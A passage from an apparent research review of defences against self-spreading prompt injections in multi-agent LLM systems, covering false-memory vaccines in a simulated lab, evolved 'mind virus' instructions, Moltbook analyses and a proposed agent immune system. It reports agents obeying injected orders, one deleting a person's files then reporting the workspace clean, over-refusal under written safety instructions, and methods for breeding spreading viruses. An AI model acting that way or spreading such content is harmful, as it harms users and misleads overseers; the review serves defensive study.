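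Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison independently. The closest related work is *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate defence that also uses simulation to act before a message spreads. It estimates how an incoming message would affect the receiving agent and the whole system, and cleans or rewrites the message if the effect looks abnormal. Shi and colleagues report that fewer attacks succeed against it than against defences that react afterwards. This lends some support to early intervention but doesn't check the figures for Cowpox or local removal.

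## False memories of refusing an attack, tested in a simulated laboratory

Cowpox and local removal both deal with malicious content that has already reached an agent's memory. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested a vaccine instead. The researchers gave agents a false memory of refusing a suspicious order, then attacked them with a different order.

### The laboratory and the attack

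Seven agents run a simulated chemistry laboratory, where their task is to improve the crystals of a porous material. Atlas manages the project, Bohr reads the literature, Curie models the experiments, Edison designs equipment, Faraday advises on reactions and safety, Gauss analyses data, and Deng writes the code that operates the laboratory's robot. The setup follows an earlier project in which a human researcher supervised the AI assistants, but here Atlas supervises them.

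The agents can message one another or run code. Before acting on a message, an agent writes down its thoughts, a plan and a criticism of the plan. Each run goes as follows:

1. The researchers send Atlas the research task, and Atlas starts to delegate.
2. After the agents have processed two messages, the researchers send a malicious instruction to one agent, chosen at random. They leave out Atlas, because of its authority, and Deng, who would probably obey at once without telling anyone.
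3. The run ends when an agent tells the robot to carry out a dangerous reaction, when the agents stop writing to one another, or when they reach a limit on messages.

The dangerous reaction counts as an explosion, and robustness is the share of runs without an explosion. The attack messages contain an invented reason for the reaction, such as an emergency or an impatient client, and a request that the agent inform its colleagues. Agents mostly passed the order on in their own words, whereas Morris II relied on exact copying.

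### Passive and active vaccines

The vaccine is a false memory placed first in an agent's history, and it doesn't mention the dangerous reaction. In one version of the passive vaccine, somebody ordered the agent to flood the laboratory to test the drains. In another, Edison told it to delete all the data logs. In both, the agent recorded that it found the order suspicious and ignored it.

In the active vaccine, the invented orders are to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address and to evacuate the building because of possible contamination. The agent doubts these orders too, but it also messages Edison about a security breach.

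The researchers, acting as the operator, installed the vaccine in every agent. The memory doesn't spread, so neither version is self-spreading. Only the warnings that the active vaccine prompts can spread from agent to agent.

For comparison, Peigné and colleagues tested two written instructions. The passive one tells agents to watch for attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the active one also tells them to alert other agents.

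### How often the laboratory survived

The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using each of 12 attack messages three times. With five models, that makes 180 runs per defence. The table gives robustness.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 94.4% | 80.6% |
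| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 80.6% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 77.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 86.1% |
| Average | 76.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 90.0% |

The active vaccine cut the number of explosions from 42 to 18, a gain of 13 percentage points. The standard error is about 4 points, so this gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The passive vaccine's gain of 7 points is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

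Peigné and colleagues call active vaccines the most reliable defence and recommend them for high-risk settings. But the active vaccine beat the two written instructions by only four or five runs out of 180, which is well within the error. They also report that they did no significance tests. (The standard errors for the gains are my own rough calculation. They treat all runs as independent, and since runs share attack messages, the true uncertainty may be larger.)

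More than half of the explosions that the active vaccine prevented (13 of 24) were in runs with GPT-4o mini. On the other four models together, explosions fell from 24 to 13 in 144 runs, which is encouraging but close to the limit of what chance could produce.

In three cases a vaccine did no better than no defence. The passive vaccine left GPT-4o mini at exactly 50%, and with the May version of GPT-4o there was one more explosion than with no defence. With the active vaccine, there were two more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Differences of one or two runs are no evidence that a vaccine did harm, but these cases mean an operator couldn't assume that a vaccine that worked on one model would work on another, even from the same company.

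The perfect scores need similar caution, even though the paper reports their error as zero. Its formula gives zero whenever every run has the same result. If the true explosion rate were 8%, 36 runs in a row without an explosion would still happen about one time in 20.

### Harmless but unusual requests

An agent could avoid blowing up the laboratory by refusing every request, so Peigné and colleagues tested cooperation separately. They took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages, and added one of the defences. They then gave each agent six harmless but unusual requests, such as assessing the toxic effects of industrial solvents on aquatic ecosystems. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had followed each request.

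| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
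| Average | 87.1% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

The averages in the last row differ from the averages of the five rows above by up to about one point. They probably include a sixth model that the table leaves out, because Peigné and colleagues report six models and 5,400 trials in the conference version of the paper, and five models would give only 4,500.

The written instructions reduced acceptance. With the August version of GPT-4o, acceptance fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and 17% with the active one. This model had no explosions with either instruction, but that may be partly because it refused almost anything odd. With the vaccines, acceptance hardly changed on most models and rose slightly on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

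Peigné and colleagues write in their abstract that the defences tend to reduce the agents' ability to collaborate. Their figures support this only for the written instructions, and later in the paper they say that vaccines don't reduce cooperation for most models. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe the vaccines as preserving cooperation, which is a fair reading of the figures but not an independent one, because Schroeder de Witt is an author of both papers.

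The difference may come from how general each defence is. An instruction to analyse all requests carefully applies to every message, including harmless ones. A memory shows the agent refusing one absurd order, so the agent can still treat ordinary requests normally.

The vaccine may have left cooperation intact partly because it was diluted in that test. In the attack test, the malicious order arrived when the agents had processed only two messages in total, so the vaccine made up most of the target's history. In the cooperation test, each agent also had seven ordinary messages in its history, which may have weakened the vaccine's effect. Peigné and colleagues assume that adding a defence later has the same effect as starting with it, but they didn't test this. If the vaccine was diluted enough to leave cooperation unaffected, it may also have protected less well against attacks.

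The test also misses some harms. An agent that did as asked but also sent its colleagues a needless warning would count as fully cooperative. None of the six requests was an urgent order like those in the vaccines. An agent that remembers doubting an evacuation order might respond more slowly to a real one, which would matter much more than refusing a literature search. As Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, accepting odd requests is only a stand-in for working well together, and a better test would measure how much the whole laboratory gets done.

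### Whether the warnings made the difference

In one run with active vaccines, Edison received the attack, obeyed it and passed it to Atlas. Atlas didn't obey. It told Bohr that somebody had reported an emergency and asked Bohr to stay alert. Bohr then sent a similar message to Edison, the first agent infected.

Both messages contain the phrase "report any unusual activity immediately", which also appears in the vaccine. So in this run a few words of the vaccine probably spread from agent to agent, although the researchers had designed the memory not to spread. In the same messages, Atlas repeated much of the attacker's false story of an emergency to Bohr, presenting it as a claim that somebody had made, and Bohr passed on a shorter version.

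It's hard to say how much such warnings helped. Every agent already had the vaccine, so Bohr might have resisted without hearing from Atlas. The active vaccine did better than the passive one on average, 90.0% against 83.3%, but the gap could be due to chance or to the different invented orders and senders the two vaccines used. The largest fall in messages from compromised agents occurred in GPT-4 Turbo with the passive instruction, which doesn't ask for warnings.

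A cleaner experiment would vaccinate only some of the agents and test whether their warnings protected the others. Another would give every agent the active vaccine and block the warnings in half the runs.

### Conditions that the researchers did not test

Every warning in these runs was a response to a real attack, but an attacker could also send a false warning. Several of the 12 attack messages already posed as security alerts, so agents can't recognise a genuine warning by its form. If a false warning said that Faraday, the agent that advises on safety, had been hijacked, the other agents might cut it off, and the run would still count as a success as long as nothing exploded.

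The agents did not copy the vaccine into one another's memories, so the experiment did not measure a rate of spread that could be used in the equations for a cure. It also did not test whether the text would still protect agents after several of them had rewritten it.

The attack messages were also fixed. An attacker who knew the vaccine could avoid the urgent tone of the vaccine's invented orders, or present the malicious order as the next step in dealing with the breach. Peigné and colleagues describe the simplicity of their attacks and defences as a major limitation, and mention stronger methods that try many versions of a prompt until one works.

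Finally, the runs were short. In an agent that works for months, the vaccine may be the first entry to drop out of the context because it is the oldest. In a system with retrieval, the vaccine helps only if the program retrieves it, which may not happen if the vaccine and the attack involve orders as different as posting a microscope and mixing chemicals. The operator could keep the vaccine permanently in the context, though it would take up some space. Agents can lose the Cowpox cure too, but another agent may send it to them again.

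### Evidence from newer models

The models in the laboratory were OpenAI products launched in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have published a test of memory vaccines on the models of 2026. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes software for comparing attacks and defences in groups of agents. The software can also apply "prompt vaccination" before a run, but the reported experiments didn't include it.

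Written security instructions had very uneven results in tests. When the user openly asked Qwen3-235B agents to do something harmful in a web browser, the instructions cut the attack's success rate from 36% to 7%. In a shared coding project where one agent had secret orders to insert a security hole, the attack succeeded 72% of the time without the instructions and 64% with them, a difference within the margin of error. A separate model that checked every action cut the rate to 12%.

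The coding saboteur had hostile orders from the start and didn't need to persuade anybody. A memory of refusing bad orders is meant for agents that somebody is trying to persuade, so I wouldn't expect it to stop such a saboteur either. This limits the attacks that the laboratory results apply to, but doesn't contradict the results.

Recent models can still pick up false content from one another. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent promoted an invented claim to five others, which could also search a simulated web. When asked alone, GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6% of the claims and Claude Opus 5 accepted 0.6%. After ten rounds of discussion, they accepted 50.4% and 39.9% on average. Believing that a product exists is much less serious than obeying an order to cause an explosion, but the result makes it risky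 to assume that a model that behaves well alone will also behave well in a group.

Yu and colleagues also compared defences, apparently on the small model Qwen3-8B, since the acceptance rate without a defence matches that model's result. A general reminder to think independently reduced acceptance of the false claim only from 84.4% to 79.7%. A correction of the specific claim, sent to every agent after the claim had spread, reduced acceptance to 27.8%. This suggests that a specific warning may work better than a general one, but the laboratory vaccines deliberately avoided mentioning the attack. However, the correction came from a central platform, which agents might trust more than another agent.

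### The objection to false memories

An operator who uses these vaccines writes events that never happened into an agent's record. Some entries cast suspicion on a colleague. In the microscope example, Atlas gives the order, and the agent's recorded reasoning is that somebody may have hijacked Atlas. The agent could later report this incident to a person as fact, and anybody investigating a real attack would have to separate the invented incidents from the real ones.

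A false incident could also spread through the warnings and remain in other agents' memories after the operator deleted the vaccine. Yu and colleagues withdrew an agent promoting a false claim after five rounds, and five rounds later the share of agents accepting the claim had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points. They tested this on two small models, and the published articles stayed on the simulated web, so a false memory might fade faster.

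The agent may also notice that the memory is false. Peigné and colleagues say they applied each defence to all agents alike. If every agent got the same text, Edison had a memory of sending itself a warning, which its instructions forbid. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models detect text that someone else has inserted into their earlier output. When the inserted text contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on the method, and it never mistook its own text for an insertion. In other cases it returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion.

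This is only a moderate problem for the vaccine. Wang and colleagues found that models resisted mainly when the inserted text went against their preferences, and a memory of refusing sabotage probably fits those preferences. But models were more likely to recognise an insertion when its style didn't match, and a stock paragraph copied into seven different agents is likely to have that problem. An agent that finds one false entry also has reason to doubt the true ones.

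The whole laboratory is fictional, including the agent's role as a manager called Atlas, so one could see the vaccine as just a worked example written as a memory. I think this is a good reason not to regard the vaccine as a wrong done to the agent, but it doesn't explain why the example has to pass as a real event. The operator could put the same exchange into the agent's instructions and label it as an example. Peigné and colleagues didn't test that version, so it's unclear whether the pretence adds any protection.

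### Storing true examples

Another option is to store attacks that really happened. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, built a defence that keeps a library of such cases for a single user. When the user reports that an attack got through, the system stores:

- a general description of the attack, without names, accounts or web addresses
- the conditions that count as a match
- harmless cases that look similar and should not count
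- a response, such as removing the malicious text, limiting one action or asking the user to confirm

Before saving the entry, the system replays the original event to check that the entry would have caught it. If the user later reports a false alarm, the system narrows the entry. A false memory of one refusal gives an agent no comparable way to learn when caution is unnecessary.

In tests that began with an empty library, 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded. Across all 80 attacks, 6.1% succeeded, which means that about 4% of the last 75 did. The library held 2.44 entries on average, so most entries must have worked against several attacks.

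The drawback is that some agents have to face the first attacks, and one successful attack would have been enough to destroy the laboratory. Weng and colleagues therefore allow a small starter set of entries, which they also call a vaccine. Volunteers wrote the entries from general security knowledge, without seeing the attacks. The entries describe kinds of attack and don't claim that the agent has experienced one. An operator could also stage an attack as a drill and save the agent's refusal as a true memory, labelled as a drill.

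True records can also help in a simpler way, by taking up retrieval slots that malicious records would otherwise fill. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a test with GPT-4o mini in which the success rate for injecting malicious records was 100% when the agent's memory was otherwise empty and 25% when it already held correct, relevant records. The rate returned to 100% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time, because that left room for the malicious ones too.

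## Warned agents that cured infected ones in the "mind virus" experiments

In the simulated laboratory, vaccinated agents never had an unprotected colleague to warn. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues published experiments in which protected agents did meet infected ones. They were studying "mind viruses", ideas or goals that cause agents who adopt them to spread them, and had not set out to build a spreading cure. Agents with a short warning in their instructions often refused the virus and also persuaded the infected agent to remove it.

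### A chain of short meetings

Each agent in the main experiment had its own isolated computer and worked in sessions. The program wiped the agent's context after each session, so the agent could carry ideas forward only in files. It started with two files, both of which it could edit. One was an empty memory file, which the agent could choose to open. The other held its standing instructions, which the program loaded into the context at the start of every session.

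This arrangement copies OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The standing instructions were normally OpenClaw's default text, which contains general advice about acting independently and respecting the user's data.

The researchers wrote a virus into one agent's standing instructions and ran many parallel sessions in which that agent met a clean one. The two could exchange messages for ten turns each. A language model then judged from the clean agent's files whether that agent had taken up the virus and would probably spread it. The newly infected agents then met new clean agents, and the process repeated.

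Four of the viruses made agents save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly tag a user's code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. To find wordings that spread, the researchers had a language model rewrite candidates over many generations and kept the best. For each action, they found a wording that spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents.

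If a carrier infects a clean partner with probability *p*, the virus grows when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* clean agents. Most carriers in these tests succeeded about 55% of the time, so meeting two clean agents each would have been enough for the virus to grow.

### One paragraph of warning

The clean agent's standing instructions ended with a one-paragraph warning that others had caught patterns of thought that try to spread. The agent was asked to recognise these patterns and "help stop the spread". If somebody asked it to do something and pass it on to the next agent, it was to treat the request as a mind virus and not comply.

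The researchers installed this vaccine, like the written instructions in the laboratory. The first wording they generated stopped all four action viruses.

They then tried to breed viruses that could beat it. Over 15 generations, they tested more than 150 candidates on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model that rewrote the viruses could read the failed conversations. No candidate got past the first new agent. One version of the advertisement, with much subtler language about spreading, infected about 5% of the agents it met. Occasionally an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the request on.

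Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that their viruses survived only if they contained clear directions to spread them, which the warning targets. This explanation is convincing for the viruses they could build, but they tested only one model and admit that a more sophisticated attack might get an agent to ignore its instructions altogether. Preventing spread also wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one agent to delete its user's files.

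The experiments didn't measure how the warning affects ordinary work. Taken literally, its rule also covers a harmless request such as "run the tests before you save your code, and tell the others to do the same". The written instructions in the simulated laboratory made agents refuse many harmless requests, and the warning might do the same. One warned agent refused a message and then apologised in case it had been a genuine systems test.

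### How the warned agents cured others

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that in "many cases" the warned agent convinced the infected one to rewrite its standing instructions. They print part of one rewritten file, from an agent that had been carrying the virus that runs an installation script. The virus was disguised as a standard recovery procedure for agents that had lost their memory. After talking to a warned agent called Aero, the infected agent replaced the procedure with an account of what had happened, which listed the virus's tricks, such as a false air of authority, and credited Aero with spotting the virus.

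Below this, the agent wrote rules for itself: it should not blindly follow instructions in this file, should consult other agents when unsure, and should assume that its own files can be compromised.

The conversation therefore produced a cure and probably also a vaccine, since the agent would read the account at the start of every later session. The account described a real event, unlike the false memories in the laboratory. It also explained why the old text was dangerous, which might help the agent recognise a different virus that used the same tricks.

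Some of the new rules could cause trouble, though. The agent now distrusts the file where its operator's legitimate instructions belong. Consulting other agents helps only if those agents are healthy. The agent had also rewritten its most important file because a stranger told it to, which is how the virus spreads. An attacker could exploit this by sending a message that claims the agent's instructions were compromised and offers a supposedly clean replacement.

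### Would the cured agents cure others?

Papadopoulos and colleagues give no number for the "many cases", so we can't estimate how often warned agents succeeded. They also didn't test whether cured agents would cure others, so they didn't show a self-sustaining chain of cures. The experiment followed infections, so after each round it dropped every agent that had stayed clean, including the warned agents that had done the curing. The agents they cured didn't go on to new meetings either.

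The printed part of the cured agent's file contains no plan to warn others. Aero had an instruction to help stop the spread, but the cured agent may have kept only the advice about protecting itself.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose 10% of agents carry the warning and the other 90% are infected. Each agent has one conversation per round, a protected agent cures an infected partner half the time, and cured agents never relapse. If only the original 10% can cure, the infected share *r* follows:

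dr/dt = −0.05r

If every cured agent starts curing others just as well, it follows:

dr/dt = −0.5r(1 − r)

Either agent in a conversation can cure the other, so there is no factor of ½ here for questioners and answerers. The infected share falls to 5% after about 58 rounds in the first case and about 10 in the second.

Even the slow version ends the outbreak. Immunising the same share of agents achieved much less in the earlier example because the immune agents didn't cure anyone. So a vaccine that makes its carriers argue with infected partners could do much better, even if it doesn't spread by itself. The cures would have to be reliable and lasting, though, and the experiments give no figures for either.

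This could be valuable once a virus is widespread. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that clearing it might otherwise require resetting most infected agents at once, because any still infected could reinfect the rest. They mention that a vaccine similar to their warning might avoid the need for this.

### Benign ideas spread more easily

A second experiment tested how well different ideas spread in a small team. Six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them an ideology and allowed it only to send messages. Two ideologies, a passion for protecting whales and a concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The harmful ones favoured the dominance of one country, or AI's dominance over people.

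The idea of AI dominance took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign ideas generally spread among agents on all the models, although DeepSeek's agents did not record the one about AI welfare in their memory files.

This is encouraging for a cure, which is also benign. But most of that spread came from one agent messaging everybody directly. When the researchers let it message only one teammate, who would have to convince the others, few agents adopted the idea. A self-spreading cure would depend on agents that receive it convincing others.

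Even a harmless idea can take up a lot of the agents' time. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that should have been writing ordinary code instead discussed whales, wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. A cure that agents found equally absorbing could stop an infection but also halt the team's work.

Attackers can also make harmful content look benign, so an agent that readily accepts helpful-sounding ideas will accept some harmful ones. The file-deleting virus spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents by describing the deletion as tidying a shared computer after its previous user. In one conversation, an agent removed a person's research notes and passwords, then reported that the workspace was clean.

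### Rewording and exact copying

Papadopoulos and colleagues also sent ideologies down chains of up to ten hops, where each hop is one meeting between a carrier and a new agent. Agents often passed the ideology on in their own words, and it changed along the way. Part of the change came from the ideology mixing with each agent's default instructions. The rest came from repeated retelling, which made the ideology shorter each time and usually more acceptable to the next agent.

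One message began as a demand for AI rights and ended as a practice of treating the next mind as real. Another began as a claim that agents owed their existence to American civilisation. After passing between agents several times, it was reduced to the claim that they depended on their processor type and operating system.

In one such chain, the content kept spreading just as well after the ideology had faded. A cure could also lose its purpose through rewording and keep spreading. For example, "delete any instruction to copy this procedure, and warn the agents you meet" might become, after a few retellings, a general request to warn other agents that doesn't mention what to delete. It would still take up the agents' time but would no longer cure anything.

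The most successful viruses avoided this by requiring exact copying. To test this, the researchers ran the four action viruses for 20 hops, wiping everything except the standing instructions each time. All four survived. The virus that tags code and the one that deletes files stayed mostly unchanged. The one that runs a script lost a large part of its text, and the advertisement split into a version close to the original and a completely different one.

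Some of the changed versions infected new agents more often than the originals. In the successful versions, agents had softened commands, credited the text to a particular agent, or added a growing list of those who had passed it on. No one designed these changes; they emerged because only the versions that spread reached the next hop.

The same selection would act on a self-spreading cure, and it would favour versions that agents tend to pass on, whether or not those versions still work. A defender could prevent this with a digital signature, but then agents couldn't adapt the cure to their own situation, and the defender would have to get them to copy a fixed text.

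### Where agents kept the content

Agents that took up an action virus usually wrote it into their standing instructions, but some put it only in another file. The difference was large:

| Carrier | Share of later carriers | Infected its partner | Didn't try | Partner resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, virus in standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
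| Later agent, virus only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap came from carriers that never mentioned the virus. When they started a new session, the text wasn't in their context, and they often missed or ignored it.

Ideologies depended less on the file of standing instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was reluctant to overwrite that file, so the evolved texts asked it to create separate documents and share them word for word, and these could spread well.

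A cure that tells agents to do something specific would probably behave more like the action viruses, and would have to get into the file of standing instructions to spread far. Operators have good reason to stop agents from editing that file. Doing so would keep out the cure, but it would also block the main route the action viruses used, so fewer agents would need curing.

Infected agents also spread the virus poorly when the researchers gave them coding tasks, because they often got absorbed in the project files and forgot to pass it on. Busy agents would presumably forget to pass on a cure too.

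### Models that refuse to replicate anything

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to the action viruses. Even the first agent, which found the virus in its own standing instructions, refused to follow it, removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were empty.

Both models objected to the replication as well as the harmful action. A Gemini agent wrote that even if the current content were benign, "establishing a self-replicating mechanism is unsafe". The researchers tried and failed to evolve benign action texts that Sonnet would spread.

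Warned agents would probably also reject a cure that included a request to copy it, because the warning instructs them to reject anything that asks them to act and pass the request on. The warning itself would fail for the same reason if somebody turned it into a chain letter.

Cautious agents block the cure, but they hardly need it. They also block the virus, so it can't spread through them to places the cure can't reach. The cure could still spread among more compliant agents. Capability alone doesn't make an agent cautious, as GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5.

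A more serious long-term problem is that copied cures will reach fewer agents if developers teach more models to reject self-replicating content. Making an exception for protective content would encourage attackers to disguise viruses as cures, just as an exception for good worms would have encouraged them to disguise harmful worms as good ones. Refusing all self-replicating content is simpler and already works well against the viruses in these tests.

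A reasoned warning may avoid the problem because it doesn't ask anyone to copy it. Sonnet was reluctant to spread instructions, but in the team experiment its agents did pick up a benign idea through conversation. In a published exchange between two Sonnet agents, the first explained what it had found in its instructions and why it looked manipulative. The second checked its own file, which was clean, then agreed and wrote that it would tell the user about the attack.

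The evidence for such warnings is still limited. Both agents in that exchange ran on the same cautious model, so the second probably needed little persuading, and it had no infection to remove. The session ended before the second agent could warn a third. Warnings that agents put in their own words can also drift, as the ideologies did. A defender therefore has to choose between having agents copy a warning exactly, which preserves its content but puts off cautious agents, and letting them reword it, which cautious agents may accept but which can lose the useful part.

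### A simulated social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of members at its peak. To find out whether a virus could spread there, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation called Clawstagram. They first let six agents fill it with posts. A new agent then browsed the site, where the latest post contained the virus. If the agent saved the virus to its files, the researchers wiped the agent's context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let the agent browse again. The virus survived only if the agent wrote a new post that infected the next agent.

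Extensive searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no text that infected the second agent in the chain. A benign version, which asked newcomers to create a file saying that they belonged to the agent network and to welcome others in the same way, also failed. One agent that took this up wrote a long philosophical post about becoming a welcomer, in which the request was almost lost.

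Agents trusted a post on a public site less than a direct message, and the other posts distracted them. Either problem would also hinder a cure. The benign version failed, which suggests that a cure wouldn't spread much further just because it was meant to help, although the simulation was small and its posts were unusually similar.

The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on agents to copy text and instead changed the installation script so that running it overwrote the agent's standing instructions. This got the virus through one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but it didn't work with Claude Haiku 4.5. They didn't test longer chains. A defender could deliver a cure the same way, but the cure would then be an ordinary program that changes a machine without its owner's permission, like Welchia.

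A defender may not need a self-spreading cure on a site like Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that any post there can reach any agent, so an attacker could simply flood the site with posts. The company that runs the site could just as easily show every agent a warning or delete the malicious post.

### Spread and warnings on the real Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts, collected up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, and then used keywords and a language model to find attempts at self-spreading content. The search found about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors.

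None of the attempts clearly spread from agent to agent. The most prominent one asked agents to post in a particular community and to add the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts posting at the same steady rate wrote most of the messages. A few other agents joined in, but activity soon died out after the seven stopped. An invented religion lasted slightly longer, but people had also shared it widely. Some of its followers may have joined because their operators were interested.

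Agents on Moltbook sometimes caution one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action. Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on other posts to contain a warning, and slightly less likely to contain an endorsement. Overall, endorsements were more common than warnings, and most comments were neither.

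Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents regulate one another without human oversight. Their keyword-based method supports a weaker conclusion. They counted a post as likely to prompt action if it contained a single word such as "use", "run" or "should", whether or not the advice was dangerous. They counted a comment as a warning if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". If one agent wrote that others should never run unknown scripts, and another agreed that such scripts were risky, the method could record this agreement with good advice as a warning against a dangerous post.

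There were also only 5,712 comments on 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no recorded comment. Most agents that read a risky instruction there would therefore have seen no warning beside it.

Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions. The warnings may have stopped some agents, or may have come too late or gone unread. Finding out would require data on what agents did next, ideally after similar posts with and without a warning.

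It's also unclear how many of the warnings the agents thought of themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites an analysis of 19,802 posts that found coordinated bot networks and social engineering attacks, which try to manipulate agents into unsafe behaviour. The people behind such networks could post false warnings as easily as false endorsements. A genuine warning on Moltbook normally stays under the post it answers, so it protects only the agents that read down to it.

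## A proposed immune system that shares vaccines, and how it could be captured

In June 2026, Shen and colleagues proposed the Agent-Native Immune System, which would spread protection much further than a warning under a Moltbook post does. An agent that had been attacked would write a vaccine, test it and send it to other agents, which would check its source and load it. Nobody has built the whole system, but the proposal is detailed enough to show where an attacker could get in.

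### How an agent would make and share a vaccine

When an agent encounters something that matches a vaccine's target, the vaccine can let it pass, block it, isolate it or raise an alert. Some vaccines are written rules, such as a list of the tools an agent may use. Others, such as steering vectors and LoRA adapters, change how the model works. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity to push it away from harmful reasoning. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software loads alongside the model's own.

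Shen and colleagues expect vectors and adapters to resist manipulative messages better than written rules do, but they report no test of this. Vectors and adapters are harder to share than written rules, because one made for a particular model generally won't work with another, and many operators rent a model whose internals they can't change.

The system would produce a vaccine as follows:

1. The agent reviews its own reasoning, memory use and tool calls for signs of an attack, and groups similar failures together.
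2. It drafts several small changes to its defences.
3. A simulator runs each draft against a collection of harmless behaviour. It rejects a draft that blocks more than a set share of this behaviour, typically 1–5%, or that makes the agent's reasoning fit its goal less well.
4. The system puts an accepted draft into use as code, and also converts it into an adapter or something similar.
5. It stores the converted vaccine and sends it to other agents.
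6. It monitors how well the vaccine works and whether new attacks get around it.

The order of these steps is a weakness. The published procedure tests the draft in the simulator but doesn't retest the converted version that other agents receive, which may behave differently. Monitoring also starts only after the vaccine has gone out. Both faults would be easy to correct.

Each vaccine travels in a message with an identifier, a version number, a date, an expiry time and a signature made with a key held in the sender's hardware. The message also contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the attack pattern. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one word changes, so it could label a known attack but wouldn't match a reworded one.

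Shen and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual framework and say they have run no large-scale experiments on false alarms, response times or how quickly attacks escape a vaccine. Some parts of the framework already exist: steering vectors and adapters are established techniques, and other groups have built three methods for automatically improving the software around a model, though to raise performance. The simulator, the exchange of vaccines and the loop that connects them are only proposals.

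### The equations for a spreading vaccine

The proposal includes a model of an outbreak. It divides agents into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*), recovered (*R*) and vaccinated (*V*):

dS/dt = −βSI + γR − δVS

dI/dt = βSI − σI

dR/dt = σI − γR

dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

- β is the rate at which infected agents infect susceptible ones.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which infected agents recover.
- γ is the rate at which recovered agents become susceptible again. (In the earlier equations, γ was the rate at which agents lost the malicious content.)
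- δ is the rate at which vaccinated agents vaccinate susceptible ones.
- ηH is the supply of new vaccinations from the automated generator.
- ω (omega) is the rate at which vaccination fades, for example because the operator updates the model or the attack changes.

The terms βSI and δVS have the same form, so in this model the vaccine spreads in the same way as the infection. Shen and colleagues define δ as the chance that a vaccinated agent blocks an attack, but in their equations it sets how fast the vaccine spreads. Vaccinated agents cannot catch the infection until their protection fades, and the vaccine does nothing for agents that are already infected.

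Suppose 80% of agents are susceptible, 10% infected and 10% vaccinated, with β = 0.8, δ = 0.5, σ = 0.1, ω = 0.2 and no supply from the generator. In one round, the infection spreads to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4% of the population, and 1% of the population recovers. The vaccine spreads to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4% and wears off in 2%. Afterwards, 69.6% are susceptible, 15.4% infected, 1% recovered and 12% vaccinated.

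These add up to only 98%. The missing 2% are the agents whose vaccination faded, because the equations take them out of *V* without returning them to *S*. The generator also adds vaccinated agents without taking them out of another group. Adding ωV to the first equation and subtracting ηH from it corrects both errors.

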